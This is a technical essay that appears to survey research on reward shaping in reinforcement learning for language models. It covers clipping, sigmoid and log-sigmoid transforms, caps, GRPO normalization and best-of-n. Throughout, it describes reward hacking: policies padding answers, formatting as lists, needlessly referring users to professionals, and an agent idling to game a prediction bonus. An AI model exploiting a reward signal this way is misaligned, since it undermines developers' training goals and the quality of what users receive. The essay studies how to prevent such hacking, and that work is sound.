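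Clipping can also change which behavior earns the most reward. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues explain that clipping makes an agent maximize how often it scores rather than how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but both count as 1 after clipping. The agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets. An agent trained on unclipped rewards, with normalized prediction targets to keep learning stable, hunted ghosts and scored higher.

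Clipped rewards worked better in some games. In Time Pilot, the agent with full rewards learned to shoot a mothership, which earned many points and took the agent to the next level. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which earned more points in the long run. Both agents counted only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds, so a large immediate reward could lead to a worse game overall. The agent with full rewards did at least as well as the other in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%.

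In a task with many separate rewards, clipping could encourage hacking. In the boat race, for example, the agent circled to collect the same items repeatedly. If each item earned 10 points and winning earned 1,000, the agent would need 101 items to outscore a win. If both rewards were clipped to 1, it would need only two. Language models are less exposed to this problem because they usually receive one score for a whole response.

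Later Atari agents, such as Agent57, stopped clipping rewards. They instead compressed their predictions of total reward, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). This keeps the numbers small enough for stable learning while still making a ghost worth more than a pellet in a game like Pac-Man.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

For language models, there is an argument for squashing based on what the scores mean. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. They want a policy that favors responses in proportion to this probability, with an exponent to control the strength:

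π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × P(good)^(1/β).

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β), where u is the reward used in training. The two expressions match if

u = log P(good) = log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Far below the reference score, u rises almost one point for each point of r. At the reference score, it rises half as fast, and above that it levels off toward its maximum of zero. The same increase in r therefore raises u more for a poor response than for one that already scores well.

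If people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, the two responses' raw scores differ by about 2.3 points. At β = 1, training on the raw reward therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scored response relative to the other by 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, and a person would see little difference between them if the reference is already good.

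The transformation depends on a sensible reference score. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues took the reference score from variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and used the 85th percentile of their scores. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so a fixed reference can flatten rewards too early on some prompts and have no effect on others. Subtracting the reference score without squashing made no difference, as expected from the mathematics of the KL penalty.

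Wang and colleagues tested the full transformation with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They trained policies with a range of KL coefficients and compared them at similar KL divergences from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, whether the judge was a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so it may have shared some of their errors, but the PaLM 2 judge was not trained on that data.

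The transformation also made two exploits much less common. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to format their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness reward often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. At the same KL divergence, policies trained on the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores.

Squashing also helps when designers add several rewards together. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second response's very high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 81% for the first response and 45% for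 the second. Wang and colleagues found that a weighted sum of raw rewards made hacking worse, because it pushed the policy toward very high harmlessness scores.

The combined reward also improved best-of-n. With a single reward, the transformation can't affect best-of-n because it doesn't change how the responses rank.

### Ceilings and the sigmoid under PPO

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a simpler formula:

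reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref).

This reward is the probability, as estimated by the reward model, that people prefer the response to the reference. Because it omits the logarithm, it lies between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid reward has no lower limit. The reference responses come from the model before reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues average the reward over ten of them by default, but using one worked about as well.

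The first experiment tested whether limiting the reward reduces hacking, by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for two passes through the prompts. Capping the reward at a ceiling such as 5 reduced hacking, and lower ceilings reduced it more. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward while raising the win rate.

They then compared several methods after one pass. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers against those of the model before reinforcement learning, so 50% means no change. The win rates in this table are adjusted for length:

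| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Scaled by mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

A win rate near zero means training ruined the model. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, a policy trained on the raw reward produced technical-sounding nonsense that began with "enchanting architectural mosaics".

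The 0% result for clipping is weak evidence about fixed caps. Fu and colleagues clipped the reward using its running mean and standard deviation, so the upper limit rose with the policy's scores, unlike the fixed ceiling of 5 in their earlier test. A policy that found an exploit would soon raise the limit and could then get more reward from it.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid had a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) in each run. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, which makes it easier to decide when to stop training. The training reward also leveled off during this period, giving developers a signal that doesn't require an outside judge.

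The results varied in further experiments on a dataset of helpful conversations. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the raw reward and Llama-3.1-8B also collapsed, while the sigmoid kept both stable. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. Under GRPO, Qwen3-4B ended with a slightly higher win rate with the raw reward (about 84%, versus 81% with the sigmoid). Llama-3.1-8B hacked the raw reward under GRPO, and its win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. It also did some hacking with the sigmoid, but its win rate ended near 62%.

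### Smaller rewards or a better shape?

Squashing changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, but it also shrinks the rewards relative to a fixed KL penalty. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so it shrinks every gap at least fourfold. Fu and colleagues compared methods using a KL coefficient of 0.005, so the penalty was at least four times as strong relative to the reward with the sigmoid as with raw scores. They had already found in a test that a stronger penalty reduces hacking without squashing.

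The three-response example shows how misleading this can be. With raw rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and c/β = 2, the exploit has a probability of 54%. Applying the sigmoid, averaged over responses from the reference policy, cuts that to about 2%, but the good answer is only at 50% and the poor answer has most of the rest. Dividing the raw rewards by four has almost the same effect, with the good answer at 50% and the exploit at 3.5%. Multiplying the sigmoid rewards by about 4.4 restores the original gap between the poor and good answers, which puts the exploit at 20% and the good answer at 66%. The sigmoid's shape still helps, but much less than the drop from 54% to 2% suggests.

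Min-max scaling provides the best evidence that size mattered in the actual experiments. Its formula is

reward = (r − lowest score so far) / (highest score so far − lowest score so far).

Min-max scaling is linear at any given time, so it doesn't reduce the exploit's advantage relative to the gaps between honest answers. It still achieved a win rate of 67.0%, close to the sigmoid's 70.8%. Scaling by the mean and standard deviation is also linear, but it failed completely. The most obvious difference between the two linear methods is the size of the resulting rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewards a standard deviation of 1, while min-max scaling gives them a total range of 1. If the extremes lie three standard deviations on either side of the mean, min-max rewards are one-sixth the size.

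Smaller rewards could reduce hacking because the KL penalty then counts for more, or because the critic has trouble learning large values. Fu and colleagues emphasize the critic, whose loss was much steadier with the sigmoid. They support this with a theorem that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. For their γ of 0.999, that limit is one million, which is far too loose to explain the difference. The weaker effect under GRPO fits both explanations, since GRPO has no critic and divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which undoes a uniform reduction.

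In theory, limiting rewards restricts how far the policy can move from the reference. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that if rewards lie between 0 and B, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most of the order of B/β. The odds between any two responses also can't change by a factor of more than exp(B/β). When B/β is 2, that factor is about 7.4, so an exploit that starts at 1% can't exceed 7%. But with Fu and colleagues' settings, B/β is 1/0.005 = 200, and a limit of e²⁰⁰ rules out almost nothing. The sigmoid runs probably stayed safe because training stopped long before the policy maximized the penalized objective.

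The shape of the transformation also made some difference. When Fu and colleagues continued training for a second pass, the win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed high with the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid experiments are stronger evidence because Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies at similar KL divergences. To reach those divergences, they used KL coefficients of about 0.02 to 0.14 for the transformed helpfulness reward and about 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw one. The transformed reward still did better, so its advantage can't come only from a stronger KL penalty. Comparing sigmoid and raw-reward runs, with the KL coefficient tuned equally carefully for each, would show how much the shape contributes in Fu and colleagues' setting.

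### Clipping and padded answers

Clipping does less against exploits that raise scores a little at a time, such as padding. *ODIN* (2024) tested clipping on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers limited each score to between −2 and 2 or between −4 and 4, and compared the results with unclipped training. GPT-4 judged the answers, and because it also tends to favor longer ones, the researchers compared policies at similar average lengths.

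With PPO, clipping rewards at some limits gave better answers than not clipping, when comparing answers close in length to the original model's. Clipping also helped with ReMax, a method that replaces the critic with the score of the policy's most likely response. But a limit of 1 hindered learning under ReMax, because it removed the incentive to find better answers. The KL coefficient mattered less once the researchers clipped the rewards, which suggests that clipping and the KL penalty have partly the same effect. The best settings depended on one another, and the researchers found no simple rule for choosing them.

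A cap can't remove a reward model's bias toward longer responses among scores below the cap. On test pairs where people preferred the longer response, the original reward model scored that response higher 86.8% of the time. Where people preferred the shorter one, it scored that one higher only 39.3% of the time, worse than guessing. A policy could therefore gain reward by padding its answers without reaching the cap.

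The researchers' own remedy was to train a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks length and one that doesn't, and use only the second in reinforcement learning. At most lengths this worked better than the original reward model, even with clipping and a length penalty. But it failed when Fu and colleagues tried it on Gemma2-2B. The length-adjusted win rate was 0%, and the answers averaged 3,672 in length, longer than with any other method in their table. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) instead groups similar scores together to deal with unreliable differences between ordinary scores.

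### Where to put the cap

A fixed cap works very well in the three-response example because the highest honest score is known. The next table compares the caps with the other transformations. The log-sigmoid uses the good answer's score as its reference, which is also the 85th percentile under the reference policy. The last column gives the highest probability of the good answer that any reward scale can produce:

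| Reward | Good answer at c/β = 2 | Exploit at c/β = 2 | Good answer at the best c/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 38% | 54% | 57% |
| Sigmoid | 50% | 2% | 67% |
| Log-sigmoid | 66% | 5% | 73% |
| Capped at 1.5 | 78% | 5% | 84% |
| Capped at 1 | 81% | 2% | approaches 97.5% |

The last column separates the effect of changing the reward's shape from the effect of changing its scale. Rescaling the raw reward can't raise the good answer above 57%, but every transformation in the table can.

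With a cap of 1, the exploit and the good answer earn the same reward, so the exploit stays 39 times rarer however large the rewards become. With a cap of 1.5, the exploit still earns half a point more, and it overtakes the good answer when c/β reaches about 7.3. The sigmoid and log-sigmoid also give the exploit a slightly higher reward, so they only raise the scale at which hacking takes over. A cap also removes heavy tails, which can make a KL penalty fail at any scale.

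A cap helps only if honest responses can score close to it. Suppose the prompt is harder, and the good answer scores only 0.2. With a cap of 1, the exploit scores 0.8 more than the good answer. At c/β = 5, the exploit's probability is 47%, compared with 2.5% when the good answer scores 1. A single cap for all prompts can be about right for easy questions and far too high for difficult ones. This is another reason to subtract a reference score for each prompt. Fu and colleagues found that sigmoid-like functions worked better with this subtraction than without it.

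A cap that is too low removes the incentive for excellent work. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's responses are excellent, with a true reward and a proxy reward of 2, which lowers the good answer's share from 39% to 34%. At c/β = 2, the average true reward is 0.81 without a cap, 0.91 with a cap of 1, and 1.25 with a cap of 2. The best cap equals the excellent answer's score. Designers rarely know the highest honest score, but they can look for the point where higher scores stop predicting better answers. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's response over the reference matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 80%, which corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid's slope there is still 0.16, compared with 0.25 at its steepest, so it continues to reward higher scores even where they no longer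 reliably predict better answers.

If designers know the true value of each response, they can do better than a simple cap. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that when rewards must lie between 0 and B, the best choice is to give B to every response whose true value is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average true value that the resulting policy achieves.

The method can fail badly when the designers have only a flawed proxy. In the original three-response example with B/β = 2, the threshold calculated from the proxy scores is 0.87, so the good answer and the exploit both receive B, which is equivalent to a cap of 1. Once B/β exceeds about 3.4, the exploit's high score raises the threshold above 1, and only the exploit earns a reward.

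## What does normalizing rewards within a group do?

Normalizing rewards within a group makes their overall size irrelevant. Responses that differ by a hundredth of a point can move the policy as far as responses that differ by a thousand points. GRPO normalizes this way, so shrinking the rewards gives little protection against an exploit, and a tiny bonus can dominate training when the responses otherwise score the same. But normalization also amplifies small differences that matter, so removing it can do harm too.

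### Why the size cancels

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of four responses earn 0 and the fourth earns 0.01. The mean is 0.0025 and the sample standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −0.5 for each of the first three responses and 1.5 for the fourth. If the fourth response earns 1,000 instead, the mean is 250 and the standard deviation is 500, so the advantages are the same.

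| Rewards | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.01 | −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025, 0.0075 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1,000 | −250, −250, −250, 750 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 3 | −1, −1, 0, 2 | −0.71, −0.71, 0, 1.41 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1,000 | −250.25, −250.25, −249.25, 749.75 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 1.50 |

The size of the gap between rewards matters only when the rewards are almost identical, because programs usually add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If ε is 10⁻⁶, a lead of 0.01 still gives the top response an advantage of almost exactly 1.5, but a lead of 10⁻⁶ gives it only 0.5.

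No advantage in a group of n responses can exceed (n − 1)/√n. Let d be one response's deviation from the mean. The other deviations must add up to −d, so their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1). Adding d² brings the total to at least d² × n/(n − 1), and dividing by n − 1 gives a sample variance of at least d² × n/(n − 1)². Dividing d by the square root of that gives the bound, which is 1.5 for 4 responses, 3.75 for 16 and about 14 for 200. Ignoring ε, a response that beats an otherwise tied group reaches the bound, however small its lead.

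Unlike a cap on the reward, normalization keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The last two rows of the table could each be a group of two poor answers, a good answer and an exploit. The good answer has an advantage of 0 when the exploit earns 3, but when the exploit earns 1,000, training discourages the good answer almost as much as the poor ones.

### Where the KL penalty goes

In the usual GRPO objective, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write it in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the KL penalty is a separate term that training subtracts after normalizing the rewards. For one prompt and a large group, the update is then roughly

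(1/σ) × gradient of the average reward − β × gradient of the KL divergence,

where σ is the group's standard deviation. This points in the same direction as an update without division and with a KL coefficient of βσ. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies σ by ten, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same. The ratio c/β, which decides the best policy in the ordinary penalized objective, no longer has that role.

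The penalty is also weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts where the responses get nearly equal rewards. In the first row of the table σ is 0.005, so the effective KL coefficient is 0.005β, compared with 500β in the second row.

If developers subtract the penalty from each reward before normalizing, the scale of the reward matters again. Suppose β is 0.04 and the fourth response is more likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, with a log ratio of 0.5, while the other three have log ratios of zero. The penalty for the fourth response is then 0.02. If its reward was 0.01, subtracting the penalty leaves −0.01, and its advantage changes from 1.5 to −1.5. If its reward was 1,000, its advantage stays at 1.5. Normalization still fixes the overall size of the update, but the penalty has more effect when rewards are smaller, as it does without division.

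### A tiny bonus that ruined training

The best evidence that the division can be dangerous comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The experiments trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where an agent earned 10 points for completing a task within 50 steps and nothing for failing. Success was rare at first, so Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next, such as its location. A program compared each prediction with the actual observation and gave it an accuracy Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for step t was

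λ × (Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), with λ = 0.1.

Over a whole attempt, these differences add up to λ × (last accuracy − first accuracy), which is never more than 0.1. That looks negligible next to the 10 points for success. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, a standard way to add intermediate rewards without changing the best policy, but the proof that the best policy stays the same doesn't apply here because Φ depends on the agent's own predictions.

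The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34% by training step 25 and then fell to zero by step 85. The collapsed agent predicted every observation correctly and used all 50 available steps. The 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter agents ended the same way. Wang names this failure after the dark room problem, a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room.

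The explanation starts with groups in which every attempt fails. The total reward of attempt i is then

R_i = C + λs_i − p_i,

where C is the reward for the failed task, s_i is the total change in prediction accuracy, and p_i is the total penalty for invalid actions. Subtracting the group's mean removes C, and the normalized advantage is

(λ(s_i − mean of s) − (p_i − mean of p)) / (standard deviation of (λs − p) + ε).

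If the prediction rewards vary much more than the penalties, and much more than ε, the denominator is close to λ times the standard deviation of s. The λ in the numerator then cancels, leaving

(s_i − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s).

Shrinking λ makes no difference until the spread of the prediction rewards is about as small as the spread of the penalties or as ε. In a group with even one success, the 10 points for success would normally account for most of the spread in total reward.

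This derivation normalizes the four total rewards, but Wang's software pooled the rewards for every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values, and normalized those. The same cancellation applies. The total prediction reward is bounded, but the standard deviation depends on the rewards for individual steps, which keep going up and down. Pooling also raises the bound on an advantage from 1.5 to about 14. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

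Wang tested the prediction with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and all three agents collapsed, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. Removing only the division prevented the collapse. The next table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter agent, all with the same random seed:

| Prediction reward | Normalization | Success late in training | Success in a final test of 140 games |
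|---|---|---|---|
| No | Mean and standard deviation | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | Mean only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | Mean only | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation, without all-fail groups | 39.6% | 40.7% |

The prediction reward did not help even without the division, since the agent did about as well with no prediction reward. Removing the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, which supports Wang's account of where it starts.

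PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by a group's standard deviation, avoided the collapse, which suggests the same cause. REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, also avoided it, although it finished at 48.4% with the prediction reward and 55.2% without it. The collapse also occurred on WebShop, a simulated online store. On its smaller version, the agent's success rate was 60.4% without the prediction reward, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% with the reward but without the division.

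The agent's control over the bonus also mattered. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success fell to 23.4%, but the agent didn't collapse. Noise doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction, but an agent rewarded for prediction can always make its surroundings easier to predict by doing nothing new. A reward for the agent's own stated confidence was even easier to game, but it didn't cause a collapse either. The agent reported high confidence almost from the start, so the responses in a group barely differed in stated confidence.

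The collapse differs from ordinary reward hacking in that the total reward fell. At its peak, the 4-billion-parameter agent earned about 3.4 points per attempt from completed tasks. After the collapse, it could earn at most 0.1 from predictions. The division made training follow small differences among failed attempts at the expense of the reward it was supposed to maximize.

Once an agent had collapsed, it did not recover. Wang took one that had been stuck at zero for 70 steps and trained it for another 50 without the division, and it still completed no tasks. Gradually reducing λ to zero over the run didn't help. Reducing it quickly, before performance began to fall, left the agent with a 40.1% success rate.

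The test of λ is weaker evidence for the derivation than it looks. The penalty for an invalid action was 0.1 points, while at λ = 0.01 a single prediction could earn at most 0.01. Penalties may therefore have supplied most of the variation in some groups, in which case λ would also have little effect on the advantages. Wang logged only averages, so we can't tell from the data whether the variation came mostly from penalties or predictions. It is better evidence that agents with the same penalties and no prediction reward never collapsed, and that the collapsed agents had perfect predictions.

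Most settings had only one run, and all the models came from one family. But all eleven runs that kept both this prediction reward and ordinary division collapsed, which is unlikely to be luck. It is much less certain how often runs with other kinds of bonus would collapse.

### Amplified noise

A reward model's scores contain random errors, which can also account for most of the difference between scores when responses nearly tie. Li and colleagues treat each score as true quality plus noise and point out that normalization rescales the combined variance to 1 for every prompt.

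Suppose the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts, while the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, both prompts add the same amount of noise to the batch. With the division, the noise in the advantages has a standard deviation of about 0.1 on the first prompt and almost 1 on the second. The division doesn't change either prompt's signal-to-noise ratio, but it does harm by giving a nearly useless prompt as much weight as an informative one.

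Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts with a reward model. Removing the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On a creative-writing benchmark the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the margins of error just overlap. When they also rewarded the model for giving varied answers, removing the division raised the average number of distinct answers per prompt from 3.35 to 5.49. Removing the division made little difference on math problems, where a program marked each answer right or wrong and the rewards had no noise. These tests measured quality and variety, but they did not directly measure hacking.

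Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, sorted prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied within each prompt, then compared the gradients. The gradient from the reward was largest for the prompts with the most variation, but prompts with almost no variation still produced substantial gradients that carried almost no useful signal. Leaving out the low-variance prompts raised the average of the best success rates on four tasks by 3.7 points under GRPO.

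The gain was only 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. We would expect this if the division makes near-ties harmful. But the gain was 6.9 points with PPO, which doesn't do this division either, so near-ties can also be harmful in other ways.

### Overconfident forecasts

Dividing by the standard deviation can distort what a model learns even when the reward has no errors. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to search the news and forecast events, and rewarded it with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the model gets the best expected score by reporting its honest probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome.

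They prove that in a large group, for a fixed set of evidence, the division replaces the honest probability q(k) of outcome k with a target proportional to

q(k) / (σ_k + ε),

where σ_k is the standard deviation of the scores when outcome k occurs. Outcomes that produce widely differing scores therefore count for less.

Take an event with two outcomes and an honest probability of 80%. Suppose the model's reports are clustered closely around 80%. If the event happens, all the reports score well and the scores are close together. If it doesn't, they score badly and a small difference between two reports makes four times as much difference to their Brier scores. The division cancels this difference in spread, which weakens the penalty for overconfidence. The target becomes

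(0.8/1) / (0.8/1 + 0.2/4) ≈ 94%.

As the reports move toward 94%, the target rises further. With small spreads and ε near zero, the target odds equal the honest odds times the odds in the current reports. The target therefore stays above the reports for any event more likely than not, and training pushes the reports toward certainty. With more than two outcomes, the target can also become flatter or shift from one outcome to another.

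The experiments match the theory. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using the Brier score in one pair of runs and a logarithmic score in another. In both pairs, the division made the forecasts progressively worse by both measures, mainly because the probabilities became too extreme. The model's top choice was correct about as often with the division as without it, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

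### Very large penalties

Normalization removes most of the size of a very large penalty, such as one designers might add after catching a model exploiting the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that in a group of n responses, as one response's reward falls toward minus infinity while the other rewards stay within a fixed range, its advantage approaches −(n − 1)/√n and every other advantage approaches 1/√n. In a group of four, these values approach −1.5 and 0.5.

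The side effect on the other responses may matter more. Suppose a group contains a poor answer with a reward of 0, a good one with 1, an undetected exploit with 3, and a second exploit that the designers have caught:

| Penalized reward of the caught exploit | Poor answer | Good answer | Undetected exploit | Caught exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.78 | −1.46 |
| −1,000 | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.503 | −1.50 |

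Making the penalty a hundred times larger discourages the caught exploit only about 2% more strongly. It also erases nearly all the difference between the other three responses, so training reinforces the poor answer almost as much as the good one. The undetected exploit gets a positive advantage with either penalty.

### When the division helps

The same amplification can rescue a reward that designers do want the model to learn from. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for following the required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs:

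| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model learned to call tools almost as accurately but never used the right format. A likely reason is that removing the division changes how much weight each group gets. If four responses tie on correctness and only one has the right format, that response's advantage is 0.75 without the division. If they tie on format and only one has the right tool call, with a reward of 3 against −3 for the others, its advantage is 4.5. With the division, both advantages are 1.5. Removing the division therefore makes the format reward count for much less, although this doesn't fully explain why use of the right format fell from 4.7% to zero. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

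*RAGEN-2* also reports a result that favors the division. On FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ground, the best success rate was 70.9% for GRPO and 23.2% for Dr. GRPO, though Dr. GRPO also treats response length differently.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then normalizes the sums across the batch. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better response earns one reward or both. GDPO's separate normalization step doubles the advantages when the better response earns both. This is an improvement when every reward is trustworthy, but it also amplifies a small reward that the model can game. When Wang normalized the prediction reward separately and limited its contribution, the agent avoided collapse but scored 27.9% in the final test, compared with 42.9% for the baseline.

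Designers often try to control a secondary reward by changing its weight, but the division can interfere with this too. If every response to a math problem is correct, or every one is wrong, all the variation comes from the reward for brevity, so its weight cancels in the division. Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight of such a reward from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Cancellation can't fully explain this, because the effect was also small with GDPO, which applies the weights after normalizing each reward separately. Liu and colleagues think the model learned the easier goal first. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than lowering its weight.

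### A separate reward scale for each prompt

A designer may want some prompts to have larger rewards than others. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, propose this to stop a model from concentrating on problems it can already solve. Their goal is to maximize pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

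pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). They prove that, with a KL penalty, the best policy for pass@k is the same as the best policy for ordinary pass-or-fail rewards multiplied by

k(1 − p*)^(k−1),

where p* is the success probability under that best policy. With k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 for a prompt with a p* of 10% and 0.004 for one with a p* of 90%. Hard prompts therefore get much larger rewards than easy ones.

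Since p* depends on the best policy, the designers have to calculate it before training. The exponential tilting formula gives the equation

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β × log(odds of p* / odds of p_ref),

where p_ref is the reference policy's success probability. Matrenok and colleagues estimated p_ref from 30 responses to each prompt. They tested the method on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, using training algorithms that don't divide by a group's standard deviation. Models trained with k above 1 usually gained less on a single attempt than those trained with k = 1, but did better when they had many attempts.

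In GRPO, this method has no effect with pass-or-fail rewards if developers just multiply the rewards. Every response to a prompt has the same multiplier, which scales both the reward's deviation from the group mean and the group's standard deviation, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. Matrenok and colleagues give three ways to avoid this. Developers can apply the multiplier after normalizing, remove the division, or keep the rewards as they are and divide each prompt's KL coefficient by the multiplier. When the reward is a fraction, such as the share of tests a program passes, their method changes the relative gaps between responses as well as the scale, so normalization doesn't cancel its effect.

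Their experiments did not measure reward hacking, but multiplying rewards on hard prompts would also multiply the reward for exploits. A multiplier of 2.9 changes the best policy in the same way as cutting the KL coefficient to about a third. If the checker has a flaw, the KL penalty would be weakest on the prompts that the model most rarely solves legitimately.

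## Does using only the ranking of responses reduce hacking?

Using only the ranking of responses can reduce hacking, because an exploit's very high score then has no effect beyond its rank. But it can't prevent hacking, because training still reinforces an exploit that ranks first. Rankings also omit how much better one response is than another, which matters when improving the policy on one prompt makes it worse on another.

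### Best-of-n depends only on rank

Best-of-n picks the same response under any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards, such as a sigmoid or multiplication by a million, because the transformation preserves their ranking. Yet Gao and colleagues found that the true reward under best-of-n eventually falls as n increases, so overoptimization can happen even when only the ranking of responses matters.

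In the three-response example, best-of-n returns the exploit whenever it appears among the n samples. It returns the good answer if the samples include at least one good answer and no exploit, which has a probability of 0.99^n − 0.60^n. This rises from 39% at n = 1 to 91% at n = 8, then falls to 37% at n = 100. The results would be the same if the exploit scored 1.001 or three million instead of 3, because it would still rank first. If it scored 0.999, just less than the good answer, the probability of returning the good answer would keep rising toward 100%.

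Ignoring the size of the rewards still helps in this example, because with the raw rewards and a KL penalty, no reward scale could raise the probability of the good answer above 57%.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when best-of-n declines. Let Q(u) be the average true reward at quantile u of the proxy reward, so that Q(0.99) describes responses that score higher than 99% of the others. Then

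average true reward under best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) shifts toward the highest-scoring responses. At n = 64, nearly half the winners come from the top 1%. The true reward can fall with n only if Q falls somewhere, and a flaw near the top may not show until n is large. If the flaw affects only the top share δ of responses, it changes the average by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of the true reward. In the example, δ is 0.01, so the limit is 8% of that range at n = 8 and 63% at n = 100.

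A reward model can rank most pairs of responses correctly and still misrank the responses it scores highest. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the true reward fell at large n.

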